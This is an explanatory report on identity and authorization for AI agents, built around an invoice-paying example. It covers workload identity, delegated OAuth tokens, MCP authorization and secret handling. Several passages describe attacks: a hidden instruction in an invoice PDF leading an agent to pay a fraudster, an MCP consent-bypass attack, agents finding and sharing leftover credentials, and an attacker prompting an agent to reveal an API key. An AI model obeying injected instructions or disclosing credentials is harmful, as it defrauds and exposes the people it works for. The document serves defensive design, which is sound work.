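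In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, would give every agent its own identity rather than a person's login, even when the task belongs to that person. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it acts only as itself, with permission to read the queue and change labels and routing. An agent that changes an engineer's servers also carries the engineer's identity on each request. The invoice agent reads a shared mailbox for the business but pays when Dana asks, so it needs its own identity for both activities, and the payment requests should also identify Dana.

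### Workload identity, step by step

Companies have long given programs their own logins, called service accounts. These distinguish a program's actions from a person's, but the password or key often sits in a configuration file, and anyone who copies it can log in as the program. A workload identity, which is issued to a running program, avoids this weakness because the program proves its identity with cryptographic credentials instead of a shared password.

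Booth and colleagues name the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) as one way to identify agents. SPIFFE defines what a workload identity looks like and how a program obtains one, and the SPIFFE Runtime Environment (SPIRE) is software that issues them. Each identity is a name made up of the trust domain, usually the issuing organisation, and the workload, for example "finance/invoice-agent".

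SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. An administrator first registers the name "finance/invoice-agent" with the server, along with the machines that may run the agent and the properties its process must have. SPIRE then goes through four steps.

1. **It attests the machine.** Attestation means checking evidence about a machine or program before trusting it. When the helper starts, it sends the server evidence of where it is running. On a rented cloud machine, this can be a document signed by the cloud provider. On the company's own hardware, it can be a proof from a security chip whose key is hard to copy. The server checks the evidence and gives the helper a certificate. This step proves that the helper is on a machine that the provider or chip vouches for, but not that the machine is free of intruders.

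2. **It attests the process.** The invoice agent's software asks the helper for an identity over a local connection, without sending a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is on the other end and looks up its properties, such as its user account, the hash (a digital fingerprint) of its program file, or the container image it started from. It compares them with the registration. A match proves that the process has the registered properties, provided the operating system's answers are true. An intruder with full control of the machine could falsify them.

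3. **It issues a short-lived identity document.** The helper creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public, and the server signs a certificate that links the public key to the name. When the agent's software connects to the order database, it presents the certificate and uses the private key to prove that the certificate is its own. The database learns that the program on the other end holds the key issued to "finance/invoice-agent". Somebody who copies only the certificate cannot use it.

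4. **It renews the document.** By default, the certificate lasts one hour, and the helper replaces it about halfway through. Renewal proves that the server still accepts the machine and still has the agent's registration. It doesn't prove that the agent has behaved well since the last certificate.

The short lifetime also limits how long a removed agent can keep working. Suppose the agent receives a certificate at 9:50 and an administrator deletes its registration at 10:05. The agent gets no replacement, but its existing certificate remains valid until 10:50. Unless the database also checks a list of withdrawn identities or somebody stops the program, the database could accept the certificate for another 45 minutes, which is a long time for an agent that can pay an invoice in seconds.

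SPIFFE was designed for ordinary services that start and stop on many machines. The code of such a service largely determines its behaviour, so identifying the code helps predict what the service will do. This doesn't hold for an agent, because SPIRE attests the software around the model, while the model may run on a provider's computers and the standing instructions may come from a database. If somebody replaced those instructions with "pay every invoice without checking", SPIRE would still issue the same identity, because the process and the machine would be the same.

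The bank has no reason to accept a certificate from Dana's company until it decides to trust the company's signing keys, and SPIFFE alone can't establish that trust. The OpenID Foundation argues that today's agents mostly rely on hand-kept lists and manually exchanged keys for this. It wants a shared way to publish which issuers, keys and tools to trust, and offers one of its own standards, OpenID Federation, as an example. In the meantime, the invoice agent will probably use its workload identity inside the company and a separate credential from the bank for payments.

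### What the identity should cover

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its code, so a company has to decide what counts as "the same agent". The OpenID Foundation separates five identities that security reviews often merge: the software, the running copy of it, the configuration that shapes its behaviour, the holder of the credential, and the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. If one copy of the invoice agent is told to draft payments and another to send them, the two share the same software identity but should have different permissions.

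Each thing to which a company might bind an agent's identity gives it different information and has its own cost.

| Bound to | What the company can establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who answers for the agent | The identity must change when the owner changes jobs |
| Software build | Which version of the surrounding program made a request | Every release needs a new registration |
| Model version | Which model chose the action | With a rented model, the company has to rely on the provider's word |
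| Configuration | Which standing instructions and tools the agent had | A harmless edit requires the same approval as a dangerous one |
| Single run | Which task a request belonged to | The number of identities grows with the amount of work |

The Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) proposes binding a short-lived identity to claims that others can verify, such as a signature over the agent's current code and model. Systems would recheck both the identity and the claims at every critical operation, which for the invoice agent would be every payment. The check works best for a model that the company runs itself, because the company can then compute the signature from the model's files.

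To tie the agent's identity to its configuration, Dana's company could build the standing instructions and tool list into the agent's container image and register the image's hash with SPIRE. Any change to the instructions or tool list would change the hash, and SPIRE would withhold the identity until an administrator registered the new image. If a new tool is supposed to trigger a new risk assessment, the administrator could enforce that by refusing to register the image until the assessment is done. This process would delay changes, and a company that edits its instructions ten times a day will be tempted to approve each change without reading it.

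Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be persistent or last only for one task. With a persistent identity, the company can assign permissions once, learn what normal behaviour looks like and follow the agent's record over months. But permissions tend to accumulate, and if the agent malfunctions during one task, it can use permissions it needed only for another.

If each run has its own identity, an organization can trace a payment to one task and end the permissions when the task ends. But if the invoice agent started a new run for every message, it would use 50,000 identities a year, each with no history for a monitoring system to compare. Some component would also have to grant permissions to each new identity automatically, and an attacker who controlled that component could create any number of agents. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* also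 notes that an agent may act for several principals within a single task, so one run does not always mean one user.

A sensible compromise is to keep "finance/invoice-agent" as a persistent name, issue short-lived certificates for it, and attach a run number to every request and log entry. The company would keep the owner's name in a register, so it can change the owner without renaming the agent. For most agents, this gives nearly all the benefit of separate identities. There is a better case for a separate identity for each customer, with separate permissions, when an agent handles several customers' confidential data.

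### Registration, ownership and retirement

A company can only give identities to agents it knows about. When employees join, change jobs or leave, the personnel department usually records it. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, says that developers can create, change or delete an agent inside a business application without involving the central identity system. Desai has a commercial interest in the problem, but agents do differ from employees in this way, because a program can be started without a personnel record.

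SPIRE's registration entries record which process may have which name, but not why the agent exists, so the company needs a second register for that. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends recording each agent's owner, access and model. For the invoice agent, Dana's company might add its purpose, its standing instructions and a date when its registration expires unless the owner renews it. A forgotten agent would then lose its access automatically.

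The company also has to share the register with the systems that the agent uses. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard for doing this automatically. One system sends another a structured message to create, update or remove an account, so a single change in the company's directory can update many applications. SCIM's basic formats describe users and groups, and a company has to extend them to record an agent's model or owner. Booth and colleagues note that SCIM provides neither authentication nor authorization. A SCIM message can create an account for the invoice agent in the order database, but the database still has to verify the agent's certificate and determine what the agent may do.

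Ownership matters most when people leave. A borrowed login has one advantage here, since closing Dana's account on her last day would normally stop her agent too, whereas an agent with its own identity keeps running. The company can suspend any agent whose owner has left until somebody else accepts responsibility for it, and can name a deputy for agents that do urgent work, such as paying suppliers.

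Retiring an agent takes more than stopping the program, because the agent may still have permissions in other systems and active refresh tokens, which are credentials for obtaining new access. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a risk framework from the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group. The dangers it lists include identities that remain after an agent has gone, dormant credentials, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains capabilities while its authorization level stays the same. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why leftover credentials matter more when agents are around to find them. Biometric Update notes that OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another.

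To retire the invoice agent, Dana's company would stop the program, delete its SPIRE registration, remove its accounts through SCIM, and cancel its tokens and keys. The bank may well not accept SCIM messages from customers, so somebody may have to remove the agent there by hand. The company should keep the agent's register entry, marked as closed, because an auditor may ask about a payment years later.

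The OpenID Foundation asks whether an agent should keep its identity or get a new one when a company updates it, and there is no agreed answer. Keeping the identity preserves the record but lets a changed agent inherit trust that an earlier version earned. Under the compromise described above, the agent keeps its name, but a new software build, model or set of instructions needs fresh approval.

### Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force

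The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). The group is developing common ways for programs to identify themselves when a request passes through several systems. SPIFFE's users have often had to arrange this for themselves. The invoice agent's requests, for example, could pass through a gateway and an MCP server before reaching the order database, which must be able to identify where they started. In August 2026, NIST described WIMSE as an emerging standard that builds on SPIFFE and OAuth.

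Work on agents specifically is less advanced. The OpenID Foundation's March 2026 submission links to an IETF draft on agent authentication, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-00. Its name shows that it is a first version, submitted by individuals, that no working group had adopted. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless updated. According to Forkast's *what is agent identity*, nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by mid-2026.

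A company that needs an agent now can use SPIFFE and OAuth, which are established, and keep its own additions small. If it puts the run number and the configuration hash in separate, clearly named fields, it can move them to a standard format later. A company that builds its access rules around one vendor's format for agent identities may have to rewrite those rules.

### NIST's ten design tenets

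NIST set out what an identity system for agents should achieve in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Harold Booth and three co-authors published on October 27, 2026. The table follows Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, which groups the ten tenets without numbering them, so the rows do not match NIST's tenets one for one. The right-hand column applies each requirement to the invoice agent.

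| Requirement | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Each agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | The mail server and the bank receive the agent's own credentials, never Dana's |
| The identity leads back to whoever launched the agent | The register names an owner, and each run records who started it |
| Access is minimal | The agent can read mail and create payments, but cannot edit the supplier file |
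| Access is temporary | Permission to pay ends when the day's invoices are done |
| Access is revocable | An administrator can stop the agent while Dana keeps working |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | A clerk approves a payment to a new account |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | Rules outside the model set the payment limit |
| Access decisions are deterministic | The same request, under the same rules and facts, always gets the same answer |
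| The record of actions is tamper-evident, and the agent cannot alter it | The agent has no permission to write to the log store |

SPIFFE and a good register do much to meet the first two requirements and help with revocation. They do little for the others, which depend on how the company grants authority, checks requests and keeps records. NIST intends the tenets to work together. According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy attack takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions. NIST also expects organisations to apply the tenets according to risk, so an agent that only searches public web pages would need less than one that pays bills.

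NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The tenets are therefore a design target, and a buyer should be sceptical of any product that claims to satisfy them all. The tenets are still useful for comparing products. Dana's company could ask a vendor which ones its system meets and how it would demonstrate each.

The NCCoE's project is meant to close the gap between the tenets and the available standards. The February 2026 concept paper, which drew more than 600 responses, proposed starting with office assistants, security agents and software development agents used inside companies, and leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The tenets also cover consumers, and the NCCoE now plans demonstrations in both company and consumer settings. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September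 the centre outlined a demonstration in DevSecOps, or software development with security checks built into each stage.

In mid-November 2026, the NCCoE still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments", though it had published a summary of the responses on a new online resource hub. The project will end with a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, with example systems built in the centre's laboratory from commercial products. A demonstration in software development should be informative about issuing and renewing identities, but it may be less informative about the invoice agent's hardest case, an irreversible payment through another organisation's system.

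### A hijacked agent still authenticates correctly

Suppose the invoice agent has everything described so far, but the hidden line in the PDF still leads it to request a payment to the false account. The agent is on the right machine, its process has the registered properties, its certificate is 20 minutes old, and its private key has never left the machine. The bank's credential is also genuine, so the bank correctly concludes that the invoice agent sent the request, and the money goes to the fraudster.

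Identity checks cannot detect prompt injection because it alters the model's context, which they do not examine. Attestation covers the machine, the process and perhaps the configuration. Even if the agent's code and model were verified at each critical operation, as the Coalition for Secure AI proposes, both signatures would still be valid. That check is useful against a different attack, in which someone replaces the agent's software. Giving each run a new identity does not help much either if the agent keeps notes, because a false account number in those notes can reach a later run whose identity is valid.

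Hashing everything the model has read is a poor way to extend identity to the context. The context changes with every email, so nobody could approve the hashes in advance, and a hash cannot distinguish a genuine invoice from a false one. Thakker likewise points out that giving credentials short lifetimes or keeping them away from the agent does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

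A separate identity can reduce the loss from an injection, but a risk assessment should give it little credit for reducing the chance that the injection misleads the model. If the agent had used Dana's login, the hidden line might also have led it to change the supplier file or read her private mail. With its own identity and narrower permissions, it can do neither. The company can also see that the agent made the payment, look for other payments from the same run, and disable the agent without locking Dana out.

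If the company gives the agent its own identity and copies all of Dana's permissions to it, the logs improve, but a hijacked agent can do as much damage as before. The company still has to decide how much of Dana's authority the agent should have when she asks it to pay, and for how long.

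## Acting for a user: delegated and limited authority

Delegation means giving an agent some of a user's authority while both remain identifiable. When Dana asks the invoice agent to pay today's invoices, the agent needs only some of her authority, and the records should show that an agent used it.

Since the bank may not accept the company's tokens, suppose the company runs its own payment service. The agent sends payment requests to this service, which forwards the ones it accepts to the bank. The company also runs an authorization server, which is OAuth's name for the system that issues tokens.

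### Impersonation and delegation

The main alternative to delegation is impersonation, in which the payment service receives a token that identifies only Dana. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020) says that a recipient of such a token cannot distinguish the program from the user it impersonates.

Impersonation is still safer than a shared password, because the authorization server can limit the token to certain actions, a few minutes or a single use. But within those limits, the payment service can't apply stricter rules to the agent than to Dana.

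With delegation, the service can identify both Dana and the agent acting for her, so it could let Dana pay a new supplier by hand but refuse the same payment from her agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends delegation for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations. Impersonation probably persists because an older service that checks only for a user's name can accept an impersonation token without changes.

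### Token exchange, step by step

Under RFC 8693, a program exchanges its tokens for a new one suited to a particular service. For one of Dana's payments, the exchange has four steps.

1. The agent's software collects a subject token, which represents Dana and comes from her login, and an actor token, which represents the agent and which the software obtains with its workload identity.
2. It sends both to the authorization server, along with the name of the payment service and the permission it wants.
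3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can contain a field called "may_act" that names the agent, and the server can base its decision on that.
4. The server issues a new token, and the software attaches it to the payment request.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "aud": "payment-service",
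  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "finance/invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "nbf": 1794823200,
  "exp": 1794823500
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the intended recipient (the audience), the permitted action, and the start and end times of the token's five-minute lifetime, in seconds since 1970. The authorization server signs the token, so the payment service can detect any change to it.

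The standard makes the actor token optional, but an exchange without it can only produce impersonation, which leaves the agent out of the record. Even when the software sends both tokens, the authorization server may issue a token that does not contain both identities. The payment service should therefore reject any agent's request whose token has no "act" field.

A token request that covers several services can also grant more access than intended. Jones and colleagues explain that the new token carries every requested permission at every requested service. If an agent needs only to read from the order database and create payments, a single token for both services would also let it create orders and read payment records. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

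The exchange is also a one-time event, so if Dana's original token later becomes invalid, the new one doesn't automatically stop working unless the company has built a way to communicate the change.

### How much authority the agent should get

RFC 8693 allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but doesn't require it, so the company needs its own rule. A good rule is that the agent may do only what three separate sets of permissions all allow:

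E = U ∩ A ∩ T

The agent's effective authority (E) is the intersection of what the user may do (U), the most the company will let this agent do for anyone (A), and what is granted for the current task (T). The Coalition for Secure AI describes something close to this in its example of an invoice agent, where gateways and services enforce both the agent's permissions and the user's.

Suppose Dana works in the northern office and the invoice agent serves clerks in every office.

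| Action | Dana's rights | Agent's ceiling | Today's task | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | All messages | All messages | Today's messages | Today's messages |
| Read orders | Northern office | All offices | All offices | Northern office |
| Edit the supplier file | Yes | No | No | No |
| Create a payment | Up to $20,000 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $5,000 | Up to $5,000 |
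| Cancel a payment | No | Yes | No | No |

Without Dana's column, she could ask the agent about the southern office's orders and learn prices that the company keeps from her. The agent would then be a confused deputy, even with no hacker involved. Without the agent's ceiling, a careless task grant could let the agent edit the supplier file. It would be a mistake to take the union of their permissions, where a service accepts a request if either the user or the agent has permission, because Dana could then cancel payments through the agent, and the agent could use all of her rights.

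A limit on each payment does not limit the total. Forty payments of $5,000 come to $200,000, so the task's grant should also have an overall limit, say $40,000. A token can include that limit, but its contents don't change as the agent spends, so the payment service has to keep the running total.

The task's grant must also be set before the model reads any email. If the model writes the grant after reading the day's messages, a hidden line in an invoice could cause it to request extra permissions. It is safer for Dana to pick "pay today's invoices" from a menu and for ordinary software to turn her choice into fixed permissions.

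When the agent isn't acting for a user, such as when it sorts the mailbox overnight, its authority is just A ∩ T. The Coalition for Secure AI separates an agent's own rights from those it uses on someone else's behalf. An agent with both kinds could try a payment under its own rights after the payment service refuses it under Dana's rights. To prevent this, the company can leave payments out of the agent's own rights.

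### Making a token specific

The scope "payments:create" in the sample token would permit a payment to anyone. Two published OAuth standards help to narrow a token like this.

Resource Indicators, published as RFC 8707 in 2020, lets a program specify the service where it will use a token. The authorization server can then restrict the token's audience to that service. If someone steals the agent's token for the order database, the payment service will reject it, provided the payment service checks the "aud" field.

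Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396 in 2023, replaces a short scope with a structured description of what the token permits. NIST attributes the standard to concern that scopes were too static and coarse. For one invoice, the description could be:

```json
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "invoice": "INV-2291",
  "payee": "supplier-318",
  "max_amount": "1840.00",
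  "currency": "USD"
}
```

This puts the single-invoice ticket described earlier into a standard format. The payee is a record in the supplier file, so an account number in an email has no effect.

The standard provides the format, but whoever defines a type of request has to decide what its fields mean and make the service enforce them. The standard also can't guarantee that the values are right. If the model copied the invoice number and amount from a forged email and the authorization server signed them without checking, the token would authorize the fraudulent payment. Software outside the model should compare the values with the order and supplier records before the server issues the token.

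### The current MCP rules

Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 28 revision, makes authorization optional, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept requests from anyone. The OAuth rules cover connections over HTTP. A program that talks to an MCP server through local standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment.

When an agent's software contacts a protected MCP server without a token, the server refuses the request and tells the software where to find the authorization server. It should also state which permissions are needed. The software then opens Dana's browser, she approves the request, and the authorization server issues a token. The software must name the intended MCP server in both the approval request and the token request, and the MCP server must reject any token issued for another recipient. The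 software must do this even if the authorization server doesn't support the feature, so a company should check that its authorization server restricts each token to the named server.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in this revision of the Model Context Protocol and finds no fundamentally new concepts among them. One change forbids a program from using the credentials it registered with one authorization server at a different one. This matters because an agent may connect to many servers run by different companies.

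#### Why a server must not pass a token on

Suppose the agent looks up orders through an MCP server, which queries the order database. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the MCP server from forwarding the agent's token to the database, even though that would be the easiest design. The MCP server has to obtain a separate token from the database's authorization server.

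Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for a service to reject tokens meant for another service. If the database accepts a token meant for the MCP server, an agent could go straight to the database and avoid the server's rate limits and request checks. The database's logs may attribute a request to the wrong program, and a thief with a stolen token could use the MCP server as a route to the data. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the tokens found there at all the others.

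The rule limits where each token can be used, but it doesn't ensure that the database receives Dana's identity. An MCP server could comply by using a token that identifies only the server and lets it read every order. The database would then return orders from all offices unless the MCP server filtered them correctly. To preserve both Dana's identity and its own, the MCP server can get its separate token through token exchange.

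#### Permissions that accumulate

If a token lacks a permission the agent needs, the MCP server can identify the missing permission in its reply, and the agent's software can ask for a new token. Under the specification, the software should request the new permission along with all those it requested before. Tabata presents this as support for long-running work, since otherwise an agent might lose one permission each time it gained another.

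The invoice agent's permissions can therefore only grow during a session. It might start with permission to read orders, gain permission to create payments, and keep both when it goes back to answering questions about orders. An email it reads then could lead to a payment. The company can limit this risk by ending the authorization after each task and requesting a new one for the next.

An agent can also ask for too many permissions at the start. If a server doesn't state which permissions a request needs, the agent's software asks for all those in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only what basic functions require, but if the server's owner lists every permission, even agents that follow the specification would ask for all of them.

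### Attenuation in a chain of agents

Dana's company might later split the work among three agents. The invoice agent would read the mail and pass each invoice to a matching agent. The matching agent would find the order and pass the result to a payment agent, which would call the payment service.

In a chain like this, the company should apply attenuation, the rule that each step of delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. The first agent's authority is E₁ = U ∩ A₁ ∩ T₁. Each later agent starts from what the one before it had, then applies its own ceiling and its own part of the task:

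Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ ∩ Aₖ ∩ Tₖ

Therefore, E₃ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ E₁ ⊆ U. Even if the payment agent has a ceiling of $50,000 because it serves the whole company, it can pay no more than $5,000 at a time for Dana's task.

The OpenID Foundation warns that without this rule, privileges can accumulate. If one agent can use email and another can use financial systems, an agent that can impersonate both has access to both systems. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that organizations also limit the length of delegation chains, and that cancelling one delegation cancel all those that follow from it.

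Under attenuation, an agent can only delegate permissions it holds, so the matching agent must have permission to create payments even though it never pays anyone. An attacker who takes over the matching agent through an injected email can use that permission. It is better for the matching agent to return its answer to the invoice agent, which then delegates to the payment agent directly. That way, the matching agent needs only permission to read orders.

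### What a chain loses under plain OAuth

Basic OAuth was designed for a user who lets one application use one service. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that starts with a person and passes through several agents to an outside service, which may be able to identify only "Agent D" as the requester. The same can happen with Dana's three agents and the payment service, depending on how the agents pass on her authority.

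| Method | Dana | Payment agent | Earlier agents | Limits set at earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent uses only its own token | No | Yes | No | No |
| The agents forward Dana's token | Yes | No | No | No |
| Each agent exchanges the token it received | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the server records them | Only as far as the final token reflects them |

With token exchange, the authorization server can place one "act" field inside another. The outermost identifies the payment agent, the next identifies the matching agent, and the innermost identifies the invoice agent. This gives an investigator a useful trail, but Jones and colleagues require the payment service to base its decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the company wants to block payments that pass through an unapproved agent, its authorization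 server has to refuse the exchange that would add that agent.

The nested fields also don't record what each agent asked the next to do. If the payment agent pays the wrong invoice, the token doesn't show whether the matching agent chose the wrong order or the payment agent misread a correct answer.

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. Agents and services from different vendors may therefore record the same delegation chain differently. His proposal, an individual draft from April 2026, would standardize the fields.

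### Transaction Tokens within a company

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a design in which each network that shares a set of security controls has one service that issues transaction tokens. When a request arrives from outside with an ordinary access token, the entry point exchanges that token for a transaction token, which states who started the request and can include details such as an invoice number and amount. Each program that handles the request receives the transaction token and can check its signature. The token lasts for minutes at most, and a program in the middle can't change the amount without invalidating it.

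This works well when the details are known at the start. But when Dana says "pay today's invoices", nobody yet knows which invoices or amounts are involved, so few details can be written into the token. The company could start a new transaction for each payment, after checking the invoice against its order. The token would protect the details from then on, but it couldn't show that they were right to begin with.

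NIST says Transaction Tokens could help ensure that authority narrows as agents delegate it. In the draft's basic flow, though, every program receives the same token, so the authority doesn't narrow. The company therefore has to make the token narrow from the start.

The draft also lets an internal program start a transaction for a user it selects from information available to it. This could be useful for scheduled work, but an agent shouldn't select the user based on an email, because the sender could then influence whose authority the agent uses.

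In early September 2026, draft 11 had consensus in the IETF's OAuth working group, which planned to submit it for final review in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that puts the agent's identity in the "act" field. That extension is at a much earlier stage, as its May 2026 version was an individual draft that no working group had adopted.

### Crossing into another organisation

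A transaction token is of no use at a supplier's ordering website, which has its own authorization server. Dana may already log in to that site through her company's single sign-on system, which means that the supplier trusts the company to identify her. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant uses this existing trust to give an application access. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a signed token in the format shown above.)

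The invoice agent's software would send proof of Dana's login to the company's identity provider, which would return a signed statement for the supplier's authorization server. That server would check the statement and issue an access token. The agent would never hold Dana's password, and the company could decide centrally which agents may connect to which outside services.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) is an OAuth working group draft, not yet a standard. Its draft 04 is dated May 21, 2026. The grant works only where the other organization already trusts the company's identity provider, and Dana's bank may not. A related standard for carrying identity and authorization between organizations is further along. According to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), the IETF's steering group had approved it by June 2026, and it was awaiting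 publication.

### Other proposals for chains

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, with two new tokens. One describes the agent. The other, a delegation token, links the agent to the user's existing identity token and states what the agent may do. A service that receives all three tokens can check who the user is, which agent is acting and what limits apply. The paper also suggests turning a user's plain-language instructions into structured permissions that a person can inspect. This would be convenient for Dana, but if a model does the conversion, she should approve the resulting permissions as well as her own instructions.

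SAGA, a security architecture that Syros and colleagues published in 2025, controls which agents may contact one another. Users register their agents with a central provider and write policies about who may contact them. The receiving agent gives the agent contacting it a token that expires after a set time or number of uses. This could keep an unknown agent from contacting the payment agent. But permission to contact the payment agent doesn't include permission to spend Dana's $5,000, so the company would still need a way to pass her limits from one agent to the next.

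Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting the authorization server. The issuer has a secret key K and signs an identifier with HMAC, a function that produces a fingerprint only someone with the key can compute:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To add a condition c₁, such as "no more than $5,000", the holder uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

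s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The holder passes on the identifier, the condition and s₁, but keeps s₀. The next agent can add another condition in the same way, but it can't remove the first, because nobody can work out s₀ from s₁. The payment service knows K, so it can recompute the series and check that the request meets every condition.

With macaroons, cryptography therefore enforces attenuation, whereas with token exchange it depends on the authorization server's policy. But an agent doesn't have to narrow its authority before passing it on, and a hijacked agent may pass on all of it. The conditions also don't show which agent added them. Unless a condition ties the macaroon to a particular holder, anyone who copies it can use it.

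Since Dana's company controls all three agents, it would probably do best with token exchange. One authorization server can apply the intersection rule at each step, record the agents involved and stop issuing tokens if something goes wrong. Macaroons work better when agents delegate so often that contacting a central server each time would be slow, or when they must keep working while that server is unavailable. SAGA and the proposal by South and colleagues address problems that grow when agents belong to different owners.

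### Does delegation cure the confused deputy?

Hardy's compiler couldn't specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. A delegated token makes that explicit, and the intersection rule limits the agent to what the user could have done. If an employee without payment rights asks the invoice agent to pay a bill, the payment service refuses the request. This solves the confused deputy problem for requests people make through the company's own systems.

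The systems that issue delegated tokens can have the same problem. Model Context Protocol describes an attack on an MCP server that connects many agents to an outside service under one fixed identity. Dana approves the connection once, and the outside service stores a cookie in her browser so it won't ask again. An attacker registers a program with the MCP server and sends Dana a link. When she clicks it, the outside service recognises the fixed identity and the cookie, and skips the approval page. The MCP server then sends an authorization code to the attacker, who can exchange it for access as Dana. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask her to approve each program separately. The July 2026 revision deprecates the automatic registration that the attack uses, but servers that still support it remain exposed.

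Delegation protects much less against the invoice with a hidden instruction. Suppose the agent requests a $4,800 payment to the fraudster's account, and the payment service accepts account numbers from the agent. The delegated token passes every check, as the agent's certificate did, because the amount is within the limit and the task includes making payments.

The limits still reduce the damage. With Dana's own login, the agent could have made any number of payments of up to $20,000 each, but with the delegated grant it can lose at most $40,000 before the payment service refuses further payments. In a NIST assessment, delegation therefore mainly lowers the impact of an injection, as a separate identity does. The company should also count losses other than money, because a hijacked agent that may read orders and reply to emails can send the northern office's prices to a stranger without exceeding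 either permission.

Limiting a token to one invoice and a payee from the supplier file makes this fraud less likely, because the agent no longer has authority to pay the false account. The agent could still misuse its remaining authority, for example by requesting tokens for the same bill under two invoice numbers. Narrower grants reduce the possible harm, but any agent that can do useful work for Dana will have some authority that a persuasive email could lead it to use against her.

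## Keeping secrets out of the model's reach

A delegated token limits what the invoice agent may do, but a thief who copies the token may be able to do the same things. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Most API keys, the fixed strings a service issues so that customers' software can call it, work the same way. NIST notes that a static API key doesn't prove who is calling and usually gives broad access, and that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

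Companies had trouble keeping secrets from leaking long before they used agents. Agents make the problem worse because the surrounding software treats any secret in the model's context as ordinary text, and stores, resends and logs it with the rest of the conversation.

### How one pasted key spreads

Suppose the bank has issued the payment service at Dana's company an API key that is valid for a year. When a payment fails, a developer pastes the key into a conversation with the invoice agent and asks it to find out why. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides what can happen next into five stages.

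1. **Introduction.** The key enters the agent system. Here it arrives in a user's message, but it could also arrive in a prompt template, a source file, a tool definition or the configuration of an MCP server.
2. **Propagation.** The software around the model copies the key to other places.
3. **Trigger.** Something causes the agent to reveal or misuse the key, such as an injected instruction, a malicious tool response or an ordinary error by the model.
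4. **Execution.** Whoever has the key uses its permissions, in this case to make payments from the company's account.
5. **Persistence.** The key keeps working outside the agent, on any computer, until it expires or the bank cancels it.

Most of the copies arise in the second stage, before anyone has attacked anything.

| Copy | How it arises | Why it is hard to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The software saves the message and sends it to the model again in every later round | The model's provider may also keep a copy |
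| Logs | The software records what it sends to the model and to each tool | Companies keep logs for months and restrict changes to them |
| Memory | The agent notes the key so that it can finish the job later | The note may sit in a separate store that nobody searches for keys |
| Generated code | The model writes a test script with the key in it | Version control keeps the old version after somebody deletes the line |
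| Error messages | A crash report repeats the failed request, including the key | The report may go to an outside error-tracking company |

Deleting the developer's message would remove only one of these copies. Since the company can't be sure of finding the others, it has to get a new key from the bank and have the old one cancelled.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes an attack on METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, a METR researcher ran agents on a rented cloud machine that held an API key for the organisation's account with a model developer. A login page protected the machine, but a flaw in the application silently disabled the login. An attacker found the site and prompted an agent to reveal the key. The attacker then used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits that the developer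 had given METR for free.

According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, nobody noticed because METR regularly runs large evaluations, so heavy use looked normal. METR also had no way at the time to put a spending limit on the key. The login flaw broke the principle of fail-safe defaults, since the application let everyone in when its access check stopped working.

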